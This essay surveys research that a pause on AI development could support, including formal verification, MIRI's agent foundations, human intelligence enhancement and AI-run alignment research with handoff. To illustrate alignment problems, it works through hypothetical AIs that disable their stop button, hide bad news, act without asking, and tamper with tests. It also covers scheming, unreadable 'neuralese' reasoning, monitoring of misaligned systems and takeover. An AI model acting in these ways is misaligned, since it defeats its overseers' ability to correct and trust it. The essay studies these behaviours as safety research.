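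Making proofs easier to produce mainly helps with the verifier, though. An AI that effortlessly wrote perfect proofs would still have approved the pumping plan on the night of the storm. Work on the world model is at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. It cites research in which world models were learned with a measurable margin of error, but presents the combined system as a vision.

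Accurate prediction isn't enough to make a world model safe either. The tank model, for example, would have predicted the water level correctly on every dry day of the year. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) makes the same point and adds that errors in what a system observes, remembers or learns from feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

The applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose are much harder outside software. An AI could translate a program into another language with a proof that the two versions behave identically. The world model would need little more than the permitted inputs and the assumed powers of an attacker, and researchers had already solved simple cases by 2024. At the other extreme, an AI would design interventions in the Earth's climate and verify that they stabilise it without damaging ecosystems. Success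 in translating programs would be weak evidence that the climate application is feasible, because most of the added difficulty is in modelling the climate.

### Can anyone specify the real world?

The main objection to the agenda is that the world is too complicated to describe well enough for a proof of safety. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for contributing to their paper, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the scheme moves the problem around, since someone still has to convince him that the world model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to work directly on which threats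 worry them and why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order, show where the objection applies. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens, for which a list of prohibited sequences might be enough. They also have a more ambitious proposal, an AI that checks any sequence and verifies that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. That would require a model of how molecular structure causes disease, and nobody has one that is close to complete. They concede that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from data.

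One of their replies to the general objection is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This avoids false confidence, but a verifier with a strict risk limit would then reject most plans in areas that people understand badly. Those areas include much of medicine and economics, where people would most want a superintelligence's help.

The paper also argues that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one successful plan, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might propose. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in billions of weights that no human expert could audit.

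The best defence of formal verification is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A regulator can challenge a written assumption that no rain enters a tank, but might not notice the same assumption hidden in a model's training data. However, Hatfield-Dodds could write down his assumptions without attempting a proof. Formal verification is worth the extra work only if the proof rules out failures that a careful list of threats would miss, which is most plausible for software and hardware.

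Verification also has a mathematical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that for any sound verification system, some cases contain more information than its rules can handle, however much computing power is available. But engineers don't need to verify every possible AI system. They can design one that is simple enough to verify, though this means giving up others that might have been safe and more useful.

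### Limiting what AI is for

Some researchers would avoid part of this difficulty by not building the most dangerous kind of system. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, an essay whose current version dates from March 2025, identifies autonomy, generality and intelligence as dangerous in combination. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would not allow anyone to build systems that have all three to a high degree.

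That leaves tool AI, which people can control and use for their own purposes. The least risky tools in *Keep the Future Human* have only one of the properties: a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is highly capable at one game. Systems with two of the properties have more uses but need much more careful management. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are harmless, but compares the difference between them and systems with all the properties to the difference between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

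A regulator could apply this scheme to the easy cases without a theory of intelligence, but would face the measurement problem again in borderline cases. Someone would have to decide how much autonomy is too much. A user might also make a general, capable model more autonomous by connecting it to other software and letting it act on its own answers.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would be general and intelligent but lack agency, the pursuit of goals through action. It would help human researchers, including those working on AI safety, and act as a guardrail on AI agents that other developers build despite the risks.

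Dalrymple and colleagues explain that Bengio would build the world model for such a system by training a neural network to estimate *P*(*T* | *D*), the probability of each theory *T* given the data *D*. Suppose an agent plans to release a new chemical into a river, and theories with a combined probability of 95% imply that it is harmless while the other 5% imply a disaster. A model trained to give the most likely answer would classify the release as harmless, but a Scientist AI would output a 5% chance of disaster, and a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the release. The method depends on the true theory being among the theories the network covers, which is another form of the missing rain problem. A guardrail also restrains only agents whose developers install it, by choice or because a government requires it.

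### Which of this work needs a pause

Only some of these proposals depend on a pause, and hardly any come with a timetable.

| Proposal | Connection with a pause | Time to maturity |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*'s research phase | Follows a ban on superintelligence and the creation of international institutions | Less than 20 years for the whole plan, according to Miotti |
| Guaranteed safe AI, from Dalrymple and colleagues | None; they want work on it now, alongside testing | None given, except "the coming years" for an automated prover |
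| Tool AI, from *Keep the Future Human* | Requires hard global limits on general AI | No date in its closing chapter; going further would require strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue |
| Scientist AI, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | None; meant to be useful even if others keep building agents | No date in its abstract |

Miotti's figure also has to cover the diplomacy. It depends on work moving unusually fast, and he warns that such projects tend to overrun. He told the Future of Life Institute that researchers can already work on formal specifications without a general theory of intelligence. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, planned to pay for some of that work with no pause in place. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) expected to support several academic groups and discussed joint funding with other countries.

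A pause would help some parts of this agenda and slow others. Experts need time to audit world models, and societies need time to agree on which risks are acceptable. But Dalrymple and colleagues expect better AI to make specifications easier to write and proofs easier to find, so a halt on AI progress would slow both tasks. They think AI below human level could do much of the proving, which suggests that this work could continue during a pause if the rules allowed narrow systems.

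Some early results could help maintain a pause. Dalrymple and colleagues list computer chips that provably work only in a permitted location or for a limited time, sensors that reveal tampering, and data-centre software that enforces a legal limit on computing power. Proofs about such devices require a model of a chip or a building, which is much simpler than a model of society. Rival governments could check the proofs without trusting each other, so these devices would be worth funding before a treaty is signed, even if nobody ever proves a superintelligence safe.

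## Research programme two: alignment theory and more capable human researchers

Guaranteed safe AI has a design, though nobody can yet build all of it. MIRI's researchers think no workable design exists for an aligned superintelligence, and that the field is too immature for anyone to say when one will. Scher and colleagues call alignment research "too nascent", and in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) MIRI hopes for a halt "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward". On this view, governments have to agree to a pause before they know how best to use the time.

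That is a candid position, but it makes the pause hard to budget for. A finance ministry can roughly estimate the cost of a programme of proofs and world models, but not the cost of searching for an approach that nobody has found yet.

### What MIRI names as the work of the pause

The main text of the 2025 agreement describes what a successful alignment field would have achieved by the end of the pause, but doesn't say what the field should study. The summary of MIRI's governance research is about as general, saying that a long moratorium would give humanity time to understand AI systems well enough to solve safety problems with confidence. It adds that narrow AI could continue to help with biology and medicine in the meantime.

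The most specific proposal is for work on human intelligence rather than AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to make some humans more intelligent and let them solve the alignment problem. They describe this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as "just one of many examples" of what to do after a shutdown, though it is the one they currently find most promising. They also want humanity to explore several other paths that don't rely on AI.

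A footnote in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares, the two best-known people at MIRI, think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and should leave it to smarter successors. They see the pause as mainly for researchers who haven't been born or enhanced yet, which someone who read only the agreement might not realise. Such a pause could last decades longer than one meant for today's alignment researchers. Others at MIRI have more hope for present-day research.

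Soares also prefers enhancement for an administrative reason. According to the same update, regulators may find it hard to tell when AI development can safely resume. In his view, enhancing people or emulating a human brain is much less risky, and it is much clearer whether it has worked. That would only partly ease the problem of the agreement's exit rules, because the enhanced researchers would still have to convince two governments that their solution was sound.

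### Agent foundations: an AI that accepts correction

Agent foundations, the theoretical work most closely associated with MIRI, is mathematical research into what goals, reasoning and agency are. Researchers do it largely without large models, by studying simple, idealised agents. They reason that if nobody can describe a safe agent on paper, even assuming unlimited computing power, nobody should expect to produce one by training.

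A central problem in alignment theory is how to design an agent that accepts correction, a property researchers call corrigibility. Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse and its only goal is to grow as many tomatoes as possible. It expects to grow 100 crates this season if it isn't stopped, but it estimates a 20% chance that the owners will press a stop button early on, in which case it will grow nothing. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80 crates. If it spends one crate's worth of effort on cutting the wire to the button, it can expect 99. So it cuts the wire to grow more tomatoes, even if it has no fear of death or dislike of its owners.

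The owners could try making the AI count a shutdown as some number of crates. If a shutdown counts as 50 crates, leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90, and the AI still cuts the wire. If it counts as 150, the AI would rather be stopped than grow tomatoes, and might start a fire so that its owners press the button. Counting a shutdown as 100 crates, exactly what the AI would otherwise have grown, avoids both problems. Leaving the button alone is then worth 100 and cutting the wire 99, so the AI leaves the wire intact. Researchers call this approach utility indifference.

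Suppose a mouse is chewing through the stop button's wire. Repairing it would take one crate's worth of effort, and the AI would gain nothing because it values a shutdown and a full season equally, so it lets the mouse carry on. For the same reason, it might build a helper robot with no stop button. The owners could add a reward for keeping the button working, but they would have to define that carefully. An AI that kept the wire in perfect condition but hid the bad news that would have made them press the button might well earn the reward.

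Another approach is to make the AI unsure what its owners want. Suppose it is considering a pesticide, and estimates a 60% chance that spraying would benefit the owners by 100 and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 200. Spraying without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If the owners would approve the spraying only if it was good for them, asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the AI asks. Later it becomes 99% sure that they would benefit, and has also noticed that they wrongly reject 5% of good ideas. Spraying without asking now has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 97, and asking only 0.99 × 0.95 × 100, or about 94, so the AI sprays without asking.

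The AI defers to its owners only while it thinks they know better, and a superintelligence would usually have good reason to think they don't. It might be right about the pesticide. But the owners most need the button when the AI is confident and wrong about what they want, and this design gives it no reason to defer then.

### Agent foundations: an AI that designs a smarter one

An AI that builds its own successor has to decide whether to trust it. Suppose an AI called A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it could build B, a smarter AI that follows the same rule. Because B is smarter, A can't list everything B will do and check each action in advance. A general argument would avoid the need for such a list: B acts only when it has proved an action safe, and whatever B proves is true, so whatever B does is safe.

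The step "whatever B proves is true" fails because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. The theorem shows that a formal system strong enough to include arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" only when it can also prove S. If A and B reason in the same system, A can therefore rely on B's proof that an action is safe only if A could already prove it, which defeats the purpose of making B smarter than A.

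A could avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger system that also assumes B's system proves only true things. A can then approve B, but B, reasoning in the weaker system, can approve only a successor whose system is weaker still. If A starts with five such extra assumptions, there can be only five approved successors, whereas designers would want trust to continue as the systems improved.

The theorem rules out one natural account of what would justify an AI in trusting a smarter one, and researchers have no generally accepted replacement. It doesn't prevent companies from training new models, because real AI models don't act on formal proofs. People can trust experts whose actions they can't predict. For example, a beginner can't guess a grandmaster's next move but can safely bet on the grandmaster to win. That bet is safe because grandmasters have beaten beginners many thousands of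 times, and a first superintelligence would have no such record.

Theorists can work on both problems with pencil and paper. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argues that computing power is nearly useless for this research and will remain so for decades, so the less of it the world has, the better. Agent foundations is therefore unusually well suited to a halt on training. But theorists can do the work now, without a treaty, and they need a pause only if they would otherwise finish too late.

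### The field's record, and why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI has changed direction several times. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved to new research directions that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

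Soares was writing about the 2017 programme, not about agent foundations. But the 2024 update says that researchers across the field, including MIRI's own, have made little progress compared with what is probably necessary, and that most of them work on questions that miss the core difficulties or assume them away. MIRI kept a small agent foundations team going through 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it.

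On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, and wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. By its own account, it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had gained some hope in governments because the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. It still thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

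MIRI's decision to retreat from research depended heavily on when it expected advanced AI to arrive. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Someone who expects alignment theory to take 30 years should give up on finishing it in nine, but should return to it if governments agree to a long halt. MIRI's retreat is therefore only weak evidence about what theorists could do in 40 years. Still, a decade of work on the greenhouse and successor problems has produced no accepted solution to either, which is not encouraging.

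Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the change in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted more experimental work and more theory that could support safety standards. A commenter on the update also disagreed, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they couldn't give up the idea of absolute rest, and thought that ordinary humans might solve the problem within ten years. If the commenter is right, the first use of a pause should be to recruit people who think differently, which is much cheaper than making people smarter.

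By December 2025 alignment research was a minor part of MIRI's work. The fundraising appeal from MIRI (2025) describes a communications team, a governance team and "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research. It lists the book, the treaty draft and several governance papers among the year's work, but no new result in alignment theory. MIRI's middle estimate for 2026 spending was about $8 million, including about $2.3 million for research, a category that covers most of the governance work as well. If a halt began tomorrow, MIRI would have only a small theory effort of its own to build on.

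### Waystations

Joe Carlsmith offers a more neutral way to compare such plans in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He separates how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls, from how competently civilisation responds. He argues that a competent response requires progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the restraint to hold off building more capable AI until it is safe to continue.

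Carlsmith uses the term "waystations" for the intermediate goals of a plan. They include a global pause, access to AI systems that can do alignment research, and access to "enhanced human labour", which covers biologically enhanced people and emulated brains. He reads the strategy of MIRI's leadership as a pause followed by enhanced human labour. Plan A also includes a pause, but uses automated researchers instead of enhanced ones. The categories can mix, since a narrow AI built for science might help researchers emulate a brain.

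He writes that a good waystation, or intermediate goal, makes it clear why the rest of the journey is much easier from there. A pause can't meet that standard alone, because stopping AI development doesn't itself make alignment easier to solve. There must also be some reason to expect researchers to become better at solving it, and for Yudkowsky and Soares that reason is human enhancement.

Carlsmith also warns against preparing only for the hardest version of the problem, since that could lead to a highly coercive and centralised world government. But he finds it disturbing that so many approaches to alignment seem to amount to a plan to die if the problem is hard. Enhancing human researchers matters most in that case, because if ordinary researchers could solve alignment in ten years, there would be little reason to wait 40 for better ones.

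### Why smarter humans

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable in principle but that humans are nowhere near a solution. They worry more that researchers can't tell when they have one. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were reliably fooled into thinking they understood how to make gold. Since there may be no second attempt at superintelligence, they want researchers who are right the first time, as Einstein was when he worked out general relativity from sparse evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations, and might eventually stop expecting ideas to work when they don't.

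The alchemy example is about equally good evidence that a field can correct its errors through better tools and methods, without smarter researchers. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, and the chemists who abandoned it were hardly cleverer than he was, but they had better balances, purer materials and a habit of publishing results that others could check. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that superintelligence doesn't allow such slow correction, and that if even Newton was fooled, alignment needs someone better than Newton. The disagreement again depends on how far lessons from weaker systems would apply to superintelligence.

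They also prefer enhanced human researchers to AI ones because humans come "pre-aligned", with roughly the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else. An enhanced researcher would need to be capable enough to work out how to build a superintelligence that stays aligned, but wouldn't need to be superintelligent.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the book's website that invites biotechnologists and funders to get in touch, also describes benefits that don't depend on solving alignment. Smarter people might create better treaties and institutions. They might also speed up science and medicine so much that the world would have less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI.

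### The routes and how long they take

**Embryo selection** is the closest to use. Some fertility companies already offer parents genetic scores for their embryos, including predicted intelligence, but the possible gain is small. If the expected IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, choosing the best of ten with a perfect genetic test would add about 11.5 points on average (1.54 standard deviations). A test whose scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the embryos' true genetic values would add about 4. A gain of 45 points, which is three standard deviations of IQ in the general population, would require something like a billion embryos even with a perfect test.

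Laboratories might get round the limit by repeating the selection. They would grow eggs and sperm from the best embryos' cells, combine them into new embryos and select again, so a generation would take months instead of decades. The reading list on the book's website includes a 2014 paper on this idea, called iterated embryo selection. The method depends on making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have bred mice from such cells but have not reported a human birth.

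**Germline editing** changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so that the child and its descendants inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos. He had tried to alter one gene to protect against HIV, and a court later jailed him. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, so a large gain would require many accurate edits and good knowledge of which variants cause differences in intelligence.

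Supporters are nevertheless optimistic about genetic methods in general. One commenter under the AI Futures Project announcement thinks these methods are very likely to be able to add two standard deviations (30 IQ points) in the first generation, and fairly likely to add between three and six or more. The commenter is mainly unsure whether the effects of many favourable variants add up or level off. Another, who posts as kman, thinks germline engineering is quite likely to work within "the next couple decades". Both write as advocates of the technology, so their dates are probably closer to what a well-funded programme might achieve than to a neutral forecast.

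**Adult enhancement** would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The book site's reading list includes a 2023 analysis arguing that adults might be able to raise their intelligence by editing the genes in their brains. Kman, who co-wrote it, now calls it "very overly optimistic" and thinks the method would need major breakthroughs in editing and in delivering the editors to brain cells. In July 2026 kman was starting an organisation that would spend its first year drawing up a roadmap of possible methods. Another commenter argues that an adult brain has already fixed many of its connections and pruned others, so a gene that helps a child's brain develop may do little for an adult.

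Brain-computer interfaces look no closer. A commenter in the same discussion lists linking several people's brains, adding long-range connections within one brain, and connecting a brain to lab-grown neural tissue, but calls them all quite speculative. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, doesn't expect interfaces to add three or four standard deviations, and says he would probably have written a different scenario if he did.

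**Whole brain emulation** means running a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Carlsmith considers it especially important because it would combine human motives with some advantages of AI. Emulations could run very fast, and people could make many copies. An emulated researcher running at 50 times human speed could do 50 years of thinking in one year. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Even a complete human diagram wouldn't be enough, because a simulation also has to reproduce how each neuron behaves. One commenter considers this the real bottleneck and thinks emulation is much riskier than most other kinds of enhancement. No supporter in that discussion gives a date for it.

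Emulation also creates a legal problem. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the treaty text on the book's website, defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. An emulated scientist would fit that definition, and a large group of fast emulations might fit the treaty's definition of superintelligence. Drafters who want to allow emulations would have to write an exception for them, and inspectors would then need a way to tell an emulated human from an AI whose owners claimed it was one.

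### The sum

For embryo selection and germline editing, the lead time is the time needed to develop the technology plus about 20 to 25 years for a child to grow up and become a researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares say a large number of these researchers would then need "a significant number of years or decades" to solve the alignment problem. The table uses ten years for this step, which is on the low side.

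| Technology ready | First enhanced researchers | After ten years of research | Compared with a 20-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Years 20–25 | Years 30–35 | 10–15 years too long |
| After 10 years | Years 30–35 | Years 40–45 | 20–25 years too long |
| After 20 years | Years 40–45 | Years 50–55 | 30–35 years too long |

Even if the technology were ready on the first day, the first enhanced children would only be starting their careers at the end of *A Narrow Path*'s 20-year minimum, so the plan can't rely on them unless governments extend the ban. Plan A's ten years would end before the children finished school. The MIRI agreement has no end date, so it could last long enough. Eli Lifland's outer range for Plan S, 30 to 100 years, would also cover most of the table.

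If a pause lasts 40 years, and enhanced children need 22 years to grow up and ten to do research, the technology has to be in use by year eight. Exceptionally gifted children might start serious work at 16 or 18, which would save several years. But there would probably be few births at first, and nobody could make the children study alignment. If 1,000 were born each year and 5% chose the field, it would gain 50 enhanced researchers a year. That is a modest number for a world programme, but several times the 10 to 20 original thinkers whom the commenter on MIRI's update could count in the field's whole history.

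Adult enhancement and emulation could in principle produce results within 20 years because they do not require waiting for children to grow up. But they are much less certain to work than methods that do. A 20-year pause planned around enhancement would therefore depend on the less developed methods, so it would be wise to run another research programme alongside.

### What the extra time is for: the dispute over AI 2040

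AI 2040 hardly mentions human enhancement, and readers of the AI Futures Project announcement asked why. One understood that the team preferred Plan A to a long halt partly because it didn't see what people would do differently with the extra time. The reader replied that enhancement "is what we'd do differently", and thinks humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The reader also argues that people shouldn't make an irreversible decision while drunk or tired, and that humanity is in a similar state now by the standards of a smarter population.

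Kokotajlo replied that enhancement is only one way the world might become better prepared. Other ways include better public reasoning, lie detectors, monitoring that protects privacy, and rules that make developers prove their systems safe. He also worries that enhanced people might race to superintelligence themselves and get there faster because they are smarter. He points out that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent but are racing anyway. In another of his examples, brain implants make their users slightly insane, and a million people still use them to build superintelligence in their basements.

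Once it was clear that the reader meant the whole population, Kokotajlo objected to the timing. He thinks it almost impossible to raise the world's average by three standard deviations within 30 years, and very unlikely even within 60 under a successful ban on AI development. Most people would first have to stop finding the technology abhorrent, and he doubts they would before the first enhanced children reached adulthood. The increase would therefore take at least about 40 years, even if everything else went quickly.

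The timing objection is convincing against a plan to enhance everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares need only a large group of researchers, so the shorter total in the table applies. The worry about racing applies to both versions. An effective halt would reduce it, because enhanced scientists would still need chips, which inspectors would be monitoring. But a few very gifted people might find algorithms that need far fewer chips. Enhancement therefore makes limits on algorithm research more important, and makes the people best able to evade those limits more likely to succeed. The reader concedes that some enhanced people might race, but expects that most would want to stop them.

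### Motives, consent and power

Carlsmith doubts that human motives are as reassuring as the word "pre-aligned" suggests. He argues that people feel safe around one another mainly because society limits what any individual can do. History offers little evidence that humans turn down power when an attempt to seize it would probably succeed. If enhanced people had the same opportunities to take over as an advanced AI, nobody should assume that they were safe. He also notes that humans may be reasonably kind but don't readily accept being shut down or modified. An emulated scientist might therefore resist such control too.

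Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fears of a power grab are reasonable. They think the problem is manageable if the people chosen are already visibly altruistic, their enhancement is slow and modest, and they work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Nobody can select an embryo for visible altruism, so if the enhanced people were children, the institution would have to choose among them once they had grown up. Those it didn't choose would have the same abilities but be outside the institution.

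Parents and doctors would also be exposing children, before they were born and without their consent, to medical risks and to the expectation that they would one day save the world. Rich families or the governments that moved first would probably get early access, which could worsen rivalry between states during a pause that depends on their cooperation. Kokotajlo says he was reluctant to write about enhancement partly because the subject provokes strong reactions.

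Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if no other solution looks as promising, these drawbacks have to be weighed against human extinction. They also regard modest enhancement as good in itself and not particularly drastic. The extinction argument is strongest if enhancement is the only promising use of the pause, but they call its prospects very uncertain. Adult volunteers can consent, which is another reason to fund research on adults even though the science is harder.

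Supporters of a halt don't have to settle the question of human enhancement in the treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would gladly work with people who reject enhancement, and would postpone the argument over whether to ban or subsidise it until after the shutdown. Governments could reasonably agree on the shutdown first, but each year they then spent arguing about enhancement would delay the first enhanced researchers by a year.

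## Research programme three: having AI systems do the alignment research

Enhanced children would take two decades to grow up. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would get extra researchers sooner, by running huge numbers of AI systems that match the best human experts and putting many of them to work on alignment. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writes that every major AI company has the same safety plan: once AI becomes powerful and dangerous, use it to work out how to make AI safe. Plan A differs mainly in how long it allows for this work, since a company in a race might have a few months, whereas governments following Plan A would keep AI at expert level for as long as the research took.

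### Useful work from AI systems nobody trusts yet

Having AI systems do alignment research looks circular, because they would already need to be trustworthy before anyone could rely on their work on making AI trustworthy. Plan A tries to avoid this problem by expecting less of the systems at first.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes companies first raising AI capability to top-expert level under the shared ceiling, and then stopping. He expects the systems to be misaligned at that point, with faults their developers never intended, such as occasional dishonesty. Safety in this middle stage therefore depends on containing and monitoring them.

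Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* why top-expert AI systems might be useful even if they are misaligned. Today's models are slightly misaligned, but people get plenty of good work out of them. He expects alignment to get gradually worse on the way to superintelligence, as systems act more independently, get better at scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim), face more situations unlike their training, and generalise in stranger ways. Top-expert systems would be more misaligned than today's models, but perhaps not so much that they always behaved as adversaries. This is a guess about systems nobody has built, and Alexander says the plan's safety doesn't depend on it.

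The next step is to make these systems trustworthy through ordinary experiments. Researchers change how they train a model, see how its behaviour changes, and try again. Kokotajlo gives examples of what the extra time would make possible.

One is cleaner training data. Suppose a model in training has to write a sorting program, but the test that scores the program has a bug and rejects every correct answer. The model can score only by tampering with the test, so training rewards tampering. Kokotajlo thinks such exercises are probably fairly common. Companies keep finding and removing them, but perfect data is not their highest priority while they are racing each other.

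Another is reasoning that people can read. A model working on a long problem now mostly has to write out its reasoning as text and read it back, so it would struggle to develop a complicated plot without leaving a written trace. A future model might instead pass on its internal states directly, as long strings of numbers that researchers call "neuralese". If neuralese were five times as efficient, a company that stuck to readable text would need five times the computing power to keep up. Few companies would accept that in a race, but they could if their rivals faced the same ceiling.

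Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of this work, with huge investment, would produce AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not robustly. Researchers would understand how a model learned the concept of honesty and came to act on it, and they would find no sign of secret plotting when they examined its internal workings. But the model might still behave differently in a situation nobody had tested, or make a mistake when designing its successor.

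### A billion researchers

Governments would wait until then to put very large amounts of AI labour into the hardest alignment problems. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, which would supply 100 billion researcher-years in a calendar year. If 5% of them worked on alignment for five years, they would supply 25 billion researcher-years, in line with Alexander's "tens of billions". Ten thousand human researchers would supply only 100,000 in a decade.

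Kokotajlo thinks that humans alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that an honest AI workforce of this size plausibly could in a few years. His estimate depends on how much of the work has to proceed at human speed. Suppose alignment would take human researchers 50 years, and 10% of that time is spent on things AIs can't speed up, such as waiting for people to understand a result and agree on how to respond. At 100 times human speed, AIs would finish the rest in under six months, so the whole effort would take about five and a half years. If AIs couldn't speed up 30% of the time, it would take more than 15 years.

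Making the AIs another ten times faster would save less than five months in either case. The length of the pause would therefore depend much more on how quickly people can follow the research than on how many AIs are doing it. Governments could shorten the pause by having people check less of the research, but they would then have to trust the AIs more.

### What the research should produce

Kokotajlo hopes the AI workforce would develop new mathematics and use it to design systems that are transparent from the start. These systems might not be neural networks, or might combine a network with something easier to analyse. In Alexander's best case, researchers replace today's trained networks with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least corrigible.

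This approach is close to guaranteed safe AI, with AIs doing most of the work, and it has the same weakness. A billion researchers could make the specification and the world model far more detailed, but people would still have to decide whether anything important was missing.

Kokotajlo also hopes for a chain of trust, in which people have good reason to trust one AI, that AI designs a better one, and so on. This is the successor problem from agent foundations, where Löb's theorem rules out the simplest solution. Kokotajlo accepts that there may be no robust solution, even with all this help, but thinks there probably is one.

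Alongside the technical research, people would have to decide what values to give the AIs, which Alexander describes as something between research and debate. The AIs could obey their governments, follow the general will of humanity, or look for moral truths on their own. He expects that countries will eventually either give AIs their national values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs will bargain over any conflicts.

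Comments on the AI Futures Project announcement show how hard these questions would be to settle. The plan's long-term rules include a ban on torture, but one of its supplements says that defining torture exactly might take an advanced superintelligence, partly because it isn't clear what makes an experience negative. Some readers wanted more attention to coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal for AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One of these readers had found that people don't necessarily identify with a version of themselves that has been thinking for a thousand years, and suggested asking instead what that future self would do to help the present one.

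If superintelligence had to wait for agreement on such questions, the pause could last far longer than the technical research. Alexander's version avoids this by letting countries differ. But a government that disliked the values its rival had chosen would have a reason to oppose ending the pause, even if it accepted that alignment was solved.

### Handoff

Handoff is the point at which humans let AI systems take over the main strategic decisions and the work of making their successors safe. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and points out that either can happen without the other. Under Plan A, humans would probably hand over trust first. Once they were relying on alignment research they couldn't fully check, a dishonest AI could do great damage even if officials still approved every decision. A treaty banning AI decision-making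 would not prevent this.

The AI Futures Project has written most about handoff in an alignment roadmap for Plan C, where a responsible company leads its rivals by only 1 to 12 months. A plan for a long pause can therefore use the roadmap's test for handoff but not its schedule. The test is whether the AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects.

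A small difference at the start could therefore matter a lot. As a very crude model, suppose each generation of AI has 80% as much misalignment as the one before. After ten generations, about 11% of the original amount would be left. If each generation had 120% as much, there would be about six times the original amount. Humans would have to judge which path the AIs were on while the difference was still small.

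The roadmap recommends a deliberate handoff to AI systems because its authors expect that companies will otherwise keep raising capabilities until humans are too slow to keep up. They consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. The roadmap also describes alternatives to handoff, including using AI labour to develop whole brain emulation, which one author guesses, with very low confidence, might take three to five years of massive effort.

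Alexander's version of the Plan A handoff is more limited. Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs final control over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, while human leaders continue to make policy. For example, if someone seized power in a coup and ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse. He argues that this would reduce the other dangers of a long wait, such as nuclear war and a breakdown of the deal, because humans cause them. The AIs could then take as long as they needed before building superintelligence, which requires a higher standard of proof.

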